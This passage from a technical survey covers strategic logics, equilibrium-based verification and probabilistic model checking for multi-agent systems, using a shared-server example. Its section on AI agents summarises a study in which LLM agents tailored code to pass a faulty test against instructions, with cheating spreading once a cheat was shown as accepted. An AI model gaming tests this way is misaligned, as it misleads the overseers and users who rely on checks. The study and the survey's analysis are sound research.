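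Real models also tend to have regularities that worst cases lack. Server 1 is jammed in about 275 billion of the 20-server system's states, but a condition on two variables describes them all. *Symbolic* model checkers compute with such conditions instead of individual states. Alur and colleagues give their ATL algorithm in this form, and Mocha implements it. The conditions can still grow exponentially, and finding out which models this happens for requires measurements on actual systems, because it can't be predicted from the complexity class.

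Even when a problem is in a high complexity class, some instances can be solved quickly. The 2EXPTIME bound for ATL* matters little if the formula is ten symbols long. Some instances are trivial even when the general problem is undecidable. For example, *a* and *b* can avoid jams by never requesting, however little they see or remember.

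## Should the other agents be assumed hostile or self-interested?

An ATL guarantee has to hold against everything the other agents could do, including what no sensible agent would do. Whether this is too strict depends on the system. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, compares a hospital lift with a self-driving car. The lift should reach every requested floor, even if a child keeps pressing the button for floor 1, so its designers can reasonably treat the users as opponents. The car's first priority is not to kill anyone, and its second is to reach its destination. If its designers had to allow for all other drivers conspiring to kill the passenger, the best strategy would be to keep the car locked in a garage.

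The alternative is to give each agent a goal and consider only what can happen when all of them pursue their goals sensibly. This approach is known as *rational verification*, and "sensibly" usually means that the agents play a Nash equilibrium. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, write the goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the temporal operators but no strategic ones. They then distinguish three questions:

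- Non-Emptiness: does the system have a Nash equilibrium?
- E-Nash: does the property φ hold in at least one equilibrium?
- A-Nash: does φ hold in every equilibrium?

A positive answer to A-Nash is the closest thing to a guarantee, but it is uninformative if the game has no equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors repeated until someone wins has none, so every property trivially holds in all of its equilibria, including both "somebody wins" and "nobody ever wins". Non-Emptiness is therefore worth checking first, to establish that an equilibrium exists.

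If an agent can guarantee its goal in the sense of ATL, it achieves that goal in every equilibrium, because otherwise the agent would switch to the strategy that guarantees the goal. The converse is false, since an agent may achieve its goal in every equilibrium only because the others have no reason to stop it.

### Two sets of goals for the shared server

Suppose the server starts in idle, *a* wants GF served_a, *b* wants GF served_b, and H has no goal and so never has a reason to change strategy. As in the strategy logic example, taking turns and always requesting are both equilibria. But H now has no reason to reset, so the server can stay jammed forever if both agents always request.

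Now suppose that the only goal of both *a* and *b* is to avoid jams, G¬jam. No equilibrium contains a jam, because either agent could have prevented it by always waiting. "There is never a jam" therefore passes the A-Nash test. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G¬jam is still false, since H has no more power than before. The server is free of jams because *a* and *b* want to avoid them, so an operator may not be able to rely on this if their goals change.

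One agent with this goal is enough. If *a* wants to avoid jams, it can guarantee this alone, so no equilibrium has a jam even if *b* wants one.

### How EVE looks for equilibria

Gutierrez and colleagues implemented their method in a tool called EVE (Equilibrium Verification Environment). Its input is a set of rules and an LTL goal for each agent, plus a property to check. The method relies on punishment, meaning that if an agent misses its goal in an equilibrium, the other agents must be able to stop it from reaching that goal by deviating.

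1. EVE converts each goal into a deterministic automaton and runs the automata alongside the system. The result is a *parity game*, in which every state has a number for each agent, and an agent achieves its goal if the smallest of its numbers that keeps recurring is even. For GF served_a on the server, we can number served_a 0 and the other states 1.
2. For each agent, EVE computes a *punishment region*, the set of states from which all the others, acting together, can keep that agent from its goal. This is a two-player game between the agent and everyone else, so the hostile coalition of ATL returns here as a threat.
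3. EVE considers each set of agents that might achieve their goals, the "winners". It removes every state outside the losers' punishment regions, and every joint move from which a loser could get outside its own region by deviating.
4. EVE searches what is left for a path on which all the winners achieve their goals. If it finds one, it has an equilibrium. Everyone follows the path, and if a loser leaves it, the others punish that agent from then on.

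For E-Nash, the path must also satisfy φ. For A-Nash, EVE searches for an equilibrium that satisfies ¬φ and returns "yes" if there is none. If there is one, its strategies are a counterexample.

When *a* and *b* want service, each agent's punishment region contains all four states, because the other agent can always request. Step 3 therefore removes nothing. Any path that eventually repeats itself is the outcome of some equilibrium, including permanent jams, a monopoly for either agent and a server that nobody uses. A property therefore holds in every equilibrium only if it holds on every path, so knowing the agents' goals doesn't let us guarantee any more properties.

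When *a* and *b* both want to avoid jams, each can keep itself safe by waiting, as long as no jam has happened yet. Both lose on any path with a jam, so EVE removes the joint move that leads to a jam.

### What the tool can handle

Gutierrez and colleagues compared EVE with PRALINE, another program that computes equilibria, and with MCMAS, a model checker that can express equilibria in strategy logic. In one test, based on a gossip protocol, several servers hold copies of the same data and alternate between serving clients and exchanging updates. Each server's goal is to exchange updates infinitely often. The table shows how many seconds each tool took to decide whether an equilibrium exists, with a limit of 7,200.

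| Agents | States | Transitions | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 761 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 2.3 | 10 | over the limit |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 17 | 255 | over the limit |
| 7 | 128 | 2,187 | 203 | 5,156 | over the limit |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 4,697 | over the limit | over the limit |

E-Nash and A-Nash took longer. With six agents, EVE needed 634 seconds for E-Nash and 336 for A-Nash, and with seven it exceeded the limit on both. On a voting protocol for access to shared data, which has far fewer states, it took under 13 minutes on each of the three questions with eight agents. In another test, two robots had to reach opposite corners of a grid with obstacles. On a 7 × 7 grid, EVE took 49 seconds on average to check whether they could do so in equilibrium without colliding.

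These systems are small. Most of EVE's time went into translating the goals and rules into a parity game, and the search that followed was fairly quick.

The tools also differ in what counts as a strategy. In MCMAS and PRALINE, a strategy depends only on the states an agent has seen, and MCMAS strategies are also memoryless. In EVE, a strategy can also depend on the moves. Moves matter because the other agents can punish a deviator only if they know who it was, and deviations by two different agents may lead to the same state. In one five-state game, EVE found an equilibrium and the other two tools reported none.

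### The cost, and some cheaper cases

Rational verification with LTL goals is 2EXPTIME-complete, like model checking for ATL*. EVE's method takes time polynomial in the number of states, exponential in the number of agents, and doubly exponential in the length of the goals. It is exponential in the number of agents because it may have to try every set of winners.

Simpler goals could reduce the computation that verification requires. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) consider two kinds in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*. The first is a goal written in GR(1), a fragment of LTL whose formulas have the form "if these conditions all hold infinitely often, so do those", where each condition concerns a single state. GF served_a and GF served_b both fit this form. The second is a *mean-payoff* goal, in which an agent receives a number in each state and tries to maximise the long-run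 average of these numbers.

| Agents' goals | Property to check | Complexity of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial for a fixed number of agents |
| mean-payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| mean-payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

For goals like those on the server, the complexity is no longer doubly exponential. But if the agents have imperfect information, the problem is still undecidable in general, as it is for ATL with perfect recall.

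Checking a proposed equilibrium is much easier than reasoning about all possible equilibria. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023) show in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* that if someone supplies every agent's strategy as a finite-state program, checking that no agent can gain by deviating takes polynomial time for most types of goal they study.

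### What each assumption requires

A worst-case guarantee requires no knowledge of what the other agents want. It still holds if they change their goals, make mistakes or work together. But often no such guarantee exists. On the server, for example, *a* cannot guarantee even one instance of service.

Supporters of rational verification answer that many worst-case failures involve behaviour that nobody would choose. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard add that it can be hard or impossible to write down how a human or a complex robot will behave, but easier to identify their goals.

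This may be true of a driver who wants to get home. But the result then depends on getting the agents' goals right, and a small error can reverse it. If the server's designer believes that *a* and *b* want to avoid jams, A-Nash confirms that there will be none. If they actually want service, some equilibria contain nothing but jams.

The answer also depends on which equilibrium the agents reach. A positive answer to E-Nash may be useful to someone who can choose every agent's strategy, as a company can for its own warehouse robots. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) states this condition explicitly for rational synthesis, which constructs strategies for a system and its environment together. The designer must be able to communicate the strategies to the other components, and those components must follow them as long as they are optimal. When the agents have different owners,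 only A-Nash is safe, but the server example shows that it may be no easier to satisfy than a requirement on all paths.

Often the designer controls only one agent, which Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard call the Leader. They fix the Leader's program and ask whether it achieves its goal whenever the other agents respond rationally, meaning that none of the others can gain by deviating. Their method builds the program into the game, so that the Leader has no choices left, and then examines the game's equilibria. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) applies the idea to reaching a target within a given cost. It also considers another standard of rationality, Pareto-optimality, which requires that no other response be better for one of the environment's goals without being worse for another.

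The problem of empty guarantees returns here in a more troubling form. Brice describes a mean-payoff game in which the Leader always receives 0. Under a stricter notion of equilibrium, subgame-perfect equilibrium, the other players have no rational response at all, so the Leader's strategy counts as guaranteeing a payoff above 1. Brice calls this the "temptation of chaos", because a strategy can pass the test by making rational behaviour impossible. The proposed repair is to consider the responses that come as close to rational as the game allows. For mean-payoff games this raises the complexity from coNP-complete to P^NP-complete. (coNP is the mirror image of NP, with short certificates for "no" instead of "yes".)

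### Positions in between

Most of the alternatives to Nash equilibrium either rule out implausible behaviour or allow for agents acting together.

**Subgame-perfect equilibrium** requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those the strategies would never produce. This excludes empty threats. Suppose H wants the server to return to idle again and again, but threatens to leave any jam in place so that *a* and *b* will take turns. The threat can be part of a Nash equilibrium because the jam never happens, so H never has to carry it out. Subgame perfection rules it out because, after a jam, H would do better to reset. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard consider this notion better suited to games that unfold over time. In their setting, it is computationally no harder than Nash equilibrium for parity goals, but for agents that want to reach a target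 as fast as possible, the complexity rises from coNP-complete to PSPACE-complete.

**Strong equilibrium** requires that no coalition can gain by deviating together while the others keep to their strategies. The **core** is a related idea from cooperative game theory. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) assumes that agents can make binding agreements through some mechanism outside the model. A joint strategy is in the core if no coalition can deviate in a way that would benefit it whatever the remaining agents did.

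That last condition is an ATL* guarantee, so Gutierrez and colleagues can describe the core in ATL*. In the server example, ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩(GF served_a ∧ GF served_b) is true in idle, which means *a* and *b* can together guarantee that both are served infinitely often. They would never both accept going without service, so every outcome in the core serves at least one of them infinitely often. This improves on Nash equilibrium, which ruled out no outcomes in this example.

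Gutierrez and colleagues point out that the worst-case condition may now be too strict for a coalition considering a deviation, since the remaining agents might have to harm themselves to block it. In a second version, the deviation only needs to succeed against responses that leave those agents no worse off than before. The problems they study range in complexity from PSPACE to 3EXPTIME.

*Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (Brice, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) assumes that agents are malicious enough to harm others when they lose nothing by it. Its solution concept is **strong secure equilibrium**, in which no coalition can harm an outsider without also harming one of its own members. The main example is the exchange of items online, where each party would like to receive an item without sending one. No protocol can make this fair in the usual worst-case sense without a third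 party everyone trusts. But suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie keep exchanging items and act as intermediaries for one another. If Charlie helps Alice cheat Bob, Bob stops dealing with both of them. Alice has gained from the fraud, but Charlie has only lost a trading partner, so he has no reason to help.

The same reasoning matters for the server. Suppose *a* and *b* take turns on a fixed schedule and H resets every jam. If *b* starts requesting on every visit to idle, it causes a jam whenever it is *a*'s turn but is still served on its own turns, so it can deprive *a* of service without losing any itself. But if each agent responds to a jam by requesting forever, *b* would lose its service too.

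The table compares four ways for *a* and *b* to behave when each wants to be served infinitely often. H has no goal and resets every jam. A coalition deviates for gain only if every member gains.

| Behaviour | Nash and subgame-perfect | Strong, and in the core | Strong secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| both always request | yes | no | yes |
| *a* always requests, *b* always waits | yes | yes | no |
| fixed turns | yes | yes | no |
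| turns, but request for ever after a jam | yes | yes | yes |

The monopoly in the second row fails because *b* has nothing to lose by causing jams. Permanent requests get a "yes" in the last column because neither agent gets any service, so there is nothing to take away from them. Since a protocol that serves neither agent can get a "yes", Brice, Raskin and colleagues state separately what a protocol should achieve and look for a strong secure equilibrium that achieves it. Deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is PSPACE-complete for parity goals.

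Retaliation protects *a* only if *b* cares about losing its own service. If *b* is broken, *a* gets no service. *Immune* equilibria cover this case by requiring that no deviation reduces anyone else's payoff, and the requirement can be limited to deviations by at most t agents. Even t = 1 rules out every equilibrium on the server in which *a* gets the service it wants, because *b* alone can always take it away, so tolerating one arbitrary fault brings back much of the difficulty of the worst case.

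An agent that cannot guarantee its goal can still choose a useful strategy without making assumptions about the other agents. A strategy is *best-effort* if no other strategy succeeds against all the same behaviours and at least one more. If *a* wants to be served at least once, always requesting is best-effort, because any strategy that waits at some point might miss the only occasion on which *b* leaves the server free. Always waiting is not best-effort, because it never succeeds. However, if *a* and *b* both always request, they jam the server every time.

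### How do AI agents behave?

This theory has rarely been applied to agents built on language models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports finding no earlier work that used model checking with strategic logics to verify that such agents follow a negotiation protocol. Its software checks each message as it arrives, which is fast enough for a live system but does not prove anything about the states the system could reach. Whether either hostility or self-interest is a suitable assumption for these agents is partly an empirical question.

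*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some of the best evidence so far, from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The agents were told not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test. The experiments test whether agents have stable goals that a modeller could write down. They do not test Nash equilibrium directly, because Vaid did not assign payoffs or compute equilibria.

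Some of the results fit self-interest. Vaid told one group of lone agents that the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents who were not told this and saw no earlier work, 4 of 68 cheated. One would expect this difference if the agents want their code accepted, because the first group had just learned how to get it accepted.

But the same model behaved very differently depending on what its teammates had done. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 4% cheated if the record contained only honest work, and 94% if it contained a cheat labelled as accepted. The rule and the available moves had not changed. The agents may have wanted acceptance throughout and used the record to learn what the system accepts, but that would not easily explain another experiment, in which an AI reviewer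 approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that the record also gives agents a method, since it shows working code that passes the test.

To model these agents as rational players, we would need to know how much they value acceptance, the rule and the example of others, which seems to depend on details such as a label in a file. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest agent also worked much better before the cheat was accepted. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82% when the record labelled it as accepted.

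The results also cast doubt on Nash equilibrium's assumption that agents deviate one at a time. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the remaining 191 that cheated on one problem rose over three rounds from 11% to 30%, or about 57 agents per network. They had no agreement or common plan. An equilibrium that tolerates ten faulty agents would not have protected against this. On a second problem, though, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so it would be hard to choose in advance how many faulty agents an equilibrium should tolerate.

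Hostility does not describe these agents well either. Most followed the rule when nothing prompted them to break it, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. These rates may not carry over to other work, because Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, ran most of the experiments on a single OpenAI model, and used only programming problems with one faulty test.

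Still, a worst-case guarantee does not depend on how often agents cheat. If the formal model includes cheating as a possible move, the guarantee holds whether an agent cheats 7% or 94% of the time. I think the worst-case assumption is the right one for outcomes that must never occur. Agents that run on the same AI model should probably be treated as one coalition, because whatever leads one to deviate may lead the others to deviate too. Where no such guarantee exists, changing the rules may be more promising than predicting what the agents will do. Vaid, for example, recommends labelling code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. An agent would then gain nothing by tailoring its code to the visible tests, and its teammates would be less likely to see cheating code labelled as accepted.

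## How are guarantees stated when chance plays a part?

Suppose each attempt by H to reset the server has a 0.1 probability of failing, independently of the others. A failure leaves the server jammed, but H can try again. If we treat each failure as a move by a hostile environment, H cannot guarantee that the server ever returns to idle, because every attempt might fail. If we use the probabilities instead, H can return the server to idle within two attempts with probability 0.99.

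A *stochastic game* is a concurrent game structure in which each combination of moves gives a probability for every possible next state, instead of a single next state. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) lists noisy sensors, unreliable hardware and deliberate randomisation as typical reasons to use one. The other agents may still be hostile, but random events follow the game's probabilities rather than any agent's goals. A guarantee now means that a coalition has a strategy that makes a property hold with at least a certain probability, whatever the other agents do.

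Like structures without chance, stochastic games can be turn-based or concurrent. If one agent makes all the choices, the game is a Markov decision process, in which the outcome depends only on that agent's choices and chance.

### Tossing a coin on the server

Agents can also create chance themselves by using a *randomised strategy*, which assigns a probability to each available move after each history. On the original server, where resets never fail, *a* cannot force the next state to be idle or jam. The table gives the probability of that outcome for each pair of moves.

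| | *b* waits | *b* requests |
|---|---|---|
| *a* waits | 1 (idle) | 0 (served_b) |
| *a* requests | 0 (served_a) | 1 (jam) |

Each row contains a 0, so *b* can defeat either move. But if *a* tosses a fair coin to choose its move, *a* succeeds with probability one half whatever *b* does. If *a* instead requests with probability r, *b* can reduce the probability of success to 1 − r by waiting or to r by requesting, so a biased coin guarantees less than one half. The fair coin still guarantees one half if *b* knows that *a* is tossing it, as long as *b* cannot see the result before it moves.

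By flipping a coin of its own, *b* can also keep the probability from exceeding one half. Without randomisation, neither side could guarantee anything in this game. By the minimax theorem, the highest probability that one side can guarantee in such a game equals the lowest limit that the other side can enforce, and this number is called the *value* of the game. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, note that finite stochastic games also have a value for all the two-sided properties they consider.

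Randomisation helps *a* with the goal that the server eventually serves *somebody*, even if H refuses to reset jams. Suppose *a* requests with probability 0.01 on each visit to idle and otherwise waits. If *b* ever requests, *a* is waiting at that moment with probability 0.99, and the server then serves *b*. If *b* waits for ever, *a* will eventually request and be served. So *a* can guarantee the goal with probability 0.99, or 0.999 if it requests with probability 0.001. Randomisation does not help *a* get service for itself, because *b* can block it by always requesting.

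The value is 1, but *a* can only approach it. If *a* never requests, *b can wait forever*, and if *a* might request on some visit, *b* can request on the same visit, creating a chance of a permanent jam.

### Formulas for probabilities and costs

Chen and Lu's probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic (PATL) attaches a probability bound to the ATL operator. The logic rPATL also covers expected rewards, which can stand for costs. Here are some formulas in the notation of Kwiatkowska and colleagues:

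- ⟨⟨a⟩⟩P≥0.5[X(idle ∨ jam)]: *a* can ensure that the next state is idle or jam with probability at least 0.5.
- ⟨⟨H⟩⟩P≥0.99[F≤2 idle]: H can ensure that the server is idle within two steps with probability at least 0.99.
- ⟨⟨H⟩⟩R^resets≤1.2[F idle]: H can ensure that the expected number of reset attempts before the server is idle is at most 1.2.
- ⟨⟨robot1⟩⟩Pmax=?[¬crash U≤10 goal1]: what is the highest probability with which robot 1 can ensure that it reaches its goal within ten steps without crashing first?

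The first formula is true in idle. The second and third are true in jam if resets succeed with probability 0.9, since the expected number of attempts is then 1/0.9, or about 1.11. In the third formula, a path that never reaches idle has infinite cost, because otherwise H could keep the cost at zero by never attempting a reset.

### How PRISM-games computes the values

The model checker PRISM-games treats the coalition as one player and everyone else as a second. If the formula limits the number of steps, the program works backwards, computing the values for n remaining steps from those for n − 1. In a turn-based state, it takes the largest or smallest value that the agent to move can obtain. In a concurrent state, it builds a matrix like the one above and solves it with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. For the coin toss, the program chooses the probabilities x₁ of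 waiting and x₂ of requesting:

maximise v, subject to x₁ ≥ v, x₂ ≥ v, x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

The solution is x₁ = x₂ = v = 1/2, so the program obtains the best strategy along with the value.

When there is no limit on steps, PRISM-games uses *value iteration*, which repeats the calculation for more and more steps until the numbers hardly change. Consider again the goal that the server serves somebody, with *b* and H both hostile. If v is the current value of idle, the matrix for the next round is:

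| | *b* waits | *b* requests |
|---|---|---|
| *a* waits | v | 1 |
| *a* requests | 1 | 0 |

This game has the value 1/(2 − v). Starting from 0, the successive values are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and, after n rounds, n/(n + 1). If the program stops when the relative change falls to one in a million, it stops at about 0.999. The true value is 1, so the error is a thousand times larger than the tolerance.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues warn that this stopping test cannot guarantee any particular accuracy. A preliminary analysis of the graph can find the states with value 0 or 1. That would solve this example, but not examples with values in between. For turn-based games, other researchers have developed methods that compute a lower and an upper bound on the value.

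The algorithm decides a formula with the bound ≥ q by comparing q with the value. It would therefore accept the claim that *a* can get somebody served with probability 1, although no single strategy achieves this.

### Equilibria with chance

PRISM-games can also look for equilibria between coalitions that have different goals. For example,

⟨⟨robot1:robot2⟩⟩max≥2(P[F goal1] + P[F goal2])

is true if the two robots have an equilibrium in which the probabilities of reaching their goals add up to 2, so that both are certain to succeed. The equilibrium must be subgame-perfect and *social-welfare-optimal*, which means that no other such equilibrium has a higher total.

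Even the best equilibrium may give the players a poor result. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) extends the method from two coalitions to any number and gives an example with three investors. Each has €10 and may invest nothing, half or all of it in a common fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally. If all three invest everything, each gains €10. But an investor who puts in only €5 while the others invest everything gains €11.67. In the only equilibrium, nobody invests, so nobody gains.

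To find equilibria between two coalitions, the program solves a small game in each state, with a separate payoff for each side. It lists all the equilibria of the small game and keeps one with the highest total payoff. Once one side's result is settled, only the other side's goal matters, so the program solves a Markov decision process instead.

For goals without a time limit, it is an open problem whether exact equilibria always exist. The program therefore looks for approximate equilibria, in which no side can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. It also requires that each side's result is eventually settled with probability 1, whatever the agents do. The shared server does not meet this condition because *a* and *b* can both wait forever, so the modeller would have to add a deadline.

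### What the case studies found

*Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2019) tested the two-coalition method on four kinds of system. For three of them, the table shows the largest model and the time taken to solve the game.

| System | States | Transitions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA, three users | 2,308,349 | 10,362,711 | 122 |
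| Robots on a 25 × 25 grid | 389,377 | 27,267,419 | 4,837 |
| Radio channel, two users | 25,921 | 178,879 | 6,937 |

The radio channel has the fewest states but took the longest. The program spends most of its time solving the small games, so its running time depends mainly on how many choices the coalitions have. When the agents have choices in almost every state, it can handle only tens of thousands of states within two hours.

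Two robots start in opposite corners of a grid, and each tries to reach the other's starting corner. A robot sometimes moves in a direction next to the one it intended, and if both enter the same cell, they crash and cannot move again. On grids of at least 4 × 4 with no time limit, both robots reach their goals with probability 1 under the equilibrium strategies. If they have just enough time to cross along the diagonal, both take it, and they are likely to crash on grids with an odd side length. With slightly more time, it is better overall for one robot to take the diagonal and the other a longer route, so their chances of success are unequal.

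In the ALOHA protocol, users send packets over a shared channel, and a packet is less likely to get through if several users send at once. After a failure, a user waits for a random number of time slots, drawn from a range that grows with repeated failures. Against hostile users, a lone user does best by randomising when it first sends, but it sends without randomising once the others have finished or the deadline is close. In equilibrium, users who have enough time send in different slots.

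If each user wants to minimise its expected waiting time, then in the social-welfare-optimal equilibrium they send in a fixed order, which favours whoever goes first. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also computed a fair *correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared random signal decides who sends next. All users then have the same expected time, and the total differs by less than 2% from that of the fixed order. On the shared server, a public coin toss could decide whose turn it is. Neither agent would gain by requesting out of turn, because that would only cause a jam.

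Kwiatkowska and colleagues measured the benefit of equilibria by computing a worst-case strategy for one side and then the best and worst results the other side could get against it. In all the results they present, the equilibrium made at least one side better off, and in almost all, neither side was worse off. In a later study, two aircraft that get collision warnings from neural networks also reached a safe separation sooner with equilibrium strategies than with worst-case ones. These gains require both sides to follow the equilibrium. A robot that relies on another to take the longer route may crash if the other doesn't.

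### Probabilistic strategy logic

Aminof and colleagues introduced probabilistic strategy logic (PSL) in 2019. Like SL, it has variables for strategies, and it can compare the probabilities that different strategies produce. For example, it can state that *a* and *b* have strategies that give them equal probabilities of eventually being served, whatever H does.

Mu, Motamed and colleagues (2024) note in *Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability* that model checking for PSL is undecidable even with a single agent. This contrasts with ATL, where a single agent with imperfect information only has to track which states are possible, and there are finitely many sets of states. With chance, the agent may also need to know how likely each state is. Suppose that H faces one of two equally likely kinds of jam, and a display identifies the right kind 80% of the time, independently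 on each reading. H can be 80% sure after one reading, 94% sure after two that agree, and 98% sure after three that agree. Infinitely many different probabilities can arise, so a program cannot simply list them all.

Model checking becomes decidable if strategies are memoryless. A strategy is then a finite list of numbers, giving the probability of each move after each observation. The program can translate the PSL formula into a statement about real numbers, addition and multiplication, and a general algorithm can decide all such statements. For the coin toss, let r and s be the probabilities that *a* and *b* request. The translation is essentially:

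there is an r between 0 and 1 such that, for every s between 0 and 1, (1 − r)(1 − s) + rs ≥ 1/2.

This is true, and r = 1/2 is the only solution. As with ATL, this approach also covers any fixed amount of memory.

Mu and colleagues add a measure of how much an agent can find out. The *degree of observability* of an event is the probability, given that the event happens, that the agent's observations rule out every path without it. In their example, one agent sends a message and another may steal it. The sender receives a warning in half of the cases where the message is stolen, so the degree is 0.5. If the same warning could also appear without a theft, however rarely, the degree would fall to 0, because the warning would no longer rule out the paths without theft. With memoryless strategies, model checking for the extended logic takes memory at most triply exponential in the length of the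 formula and doubly exponential in the size of the system.

### Bounds on every step

PATL bounds the probability of a whole path. *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes a logic called PAMC that bounds the probability at each step instead. One of its formulas states that a coalition can always keep the system in a safe region for one more step with probability at least 0.9. This guarantee can be weak over many steps. If the probability is exactly 0.9 at each step, the system is still safe after ten steps with probability 0.35, and after fifty with probability 0.005.

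PAMC and PATL can each express properties that the other cannot. PAMC's main advantage is that a program can check whether a set of requirements is contradictory. Zhang and colleagues prove that this check takes at most exponential time. When they wrote, it was not known whether any algorithm could do the same for PATL. The time needed for model checking with PAMC grows polynomially with the size of the model, but exponentially with how deeply the formula alternates between "eventually" and "always" conditions.

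### When the probabilities are wrong

A probabilistic guarantee is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. If each reset succeeds with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is 0.96 instead of 0.99. Small errors matter more over long periods. If one reset in a thousand fails, 100 resets in a row succeed with probability 0.90, but if two in a thousand fail, the probability is 0.82.

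Wrongly assuming that the attempts are independent can do more damage. If resets fail because of a broken cable, the second attempt will fail whenever the first does. The probability of success then stays at 0.9, the correct figure for a single attempt, however often H tries.

Some guarantees do not depend on the exact probabilities. If attempts are independent and each has the same nonzero chance of success, H can eventually clear a jam with probability 1. In other cases, the modeller can specify a range and let an imaginary opponent choose the worst value in it. If the chance of a successful reset is between 0.8 and 0.95, H can guarantee success within two attempts with probability at least 0.96.

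Randomised strategies have the same weakness. If *a* chooses "request" with probability 0.6, *b* can reduce the probability of idle or jam to 0.4 by always waiting. If *a* uses a random number generator that *b* can predict, *b* can reduce that probability to 0.

Modelling another agent's behaviour as chance is riskier still. In Vaid's experiments, agents in teams rarely cheated until they saw a cheat accepted, and then nearly all of them did. A model that assigned cheating a fixed, low probability would have been badly wrong as soon as one cheat was accepted. When behaviour depends this much on circumstances, it is safer to model cheating as a move that the agent may choose.

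## What can agents guarantee with limited budgets or simple strategies?

In the logics so far, agents can make any available move as often as they like and follow strategies of any length. But real moves use up energy, money or time, and people can't follow a strategy with a thousand cases. If a logic leaves out these limits, the formula for "the robot can reach its goal" can be true even when the robot's battery would run flat halfway through the plan.

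### Putting a price on moves

In 2010, Alechina, Logan, Nguyen and Rakib introduced resource-bounded ATL (RB-ATL), in which each move uses a fixed amount of each resource and a coalition A has a budget b, such as 3 units of energy and 1 of money. ⟨⟨A^b⟩⟩φ is true if A has a strategy that guarantees φ and keeps A's total resource use within b at every point on every path. The budget doesn't limit the other agents, so A has to succeed against opponents with unlimited resources. Every agent can also do nothing in any state, which uses no resources. With an unlimited budget, the operator means the same as in ATL.

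Suppose each reset of the server uses one unit of H's budget and all other moves use none. If *a* and *b* request on every visit to idle, every second state is a jam, which H can leave only by resetting the server. With a budget of n, H can clear n jams, but jam number n + 1 is permanent. So if we allow ATL* goals, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩GF idle is true in every state, while ⟨⟨H^n⟩⟩GF idle is false for every finite n.

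Budgets also make memory more important. In jam, ⟨⟨H^1⟩⟩F idle is true, but the memoryless strategy "always reset" does not establish this, because it would exceed the budget if more jams followed. H has to reset once and use the free move from then on.

If moves only consume resources, a model checker can start with small budgets and work upwards, finding the set of states from which the coalition can succeed with each budget. For example, a state belongs to the set for budget 5 if the coalition has a move that uses 2 units and is certain to lead into the set for budget 3. For "H can reach idle", the set for budget 0 contains idle and the two served states, and the set for budget 1 also contains jam. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2017) report in *The virtues of idleness* that checking time grows polynomially with the size of the model and formula but exponentially with the number of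 resources. With only one resource, checking is no harder than for ATL.

### Does a nested operator renew the budget?

In RB-ATL, each operator starts with its own budget. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(jam → ⟨⟨H^1⟩⟩X idle) is therefore true on the server, because H gets a new unit at every jam. The formula limits H to one unit per jam but does not limit the total H uses.

Bulling and Farwer, in *On the (Un-)Decidability of Model Checking Resource-Bounded Agents*, define a logic with a second kind of operator, under which agents have only what remains from before. With ↓ for the remaining budget, the requirement that H can undo a jam and, if another follows at once, undo that one too becomes

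⟨⟨H^n⟩⟩X(idle ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X(jam → ⟨⟨H^↓⟩⟩X idle)).

In jam, this is true for n = 2 but false for n = 1. If we replace ↓ with a fresh budget of 1, it is also true for n = 1.

The difference matters in an example from Alechina and colleagues, where a robot must move to a position from which it can send data to its base forever. A move uses 2 units of energy, sending uses 1, and charging at the destination produces 1. The environment can obstruct the robot once, so that it needs two moves. In the worst case, the robot uses 4 units on the way and needs a fifth to send its first message, after which it can alternate between charging and sending. If the inner operator provides a fresh unit, the formula is true for an initial budget of 4, but a real robot that starts with 4 units could arrive with a flat battery.

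In the same example, assuming that opponents have unlimited resources overstates how much energy the robot needs. Obstructing also uses energy, and if the environment has none, the robot needs 3 units instead of 5.

### When resources can also grow

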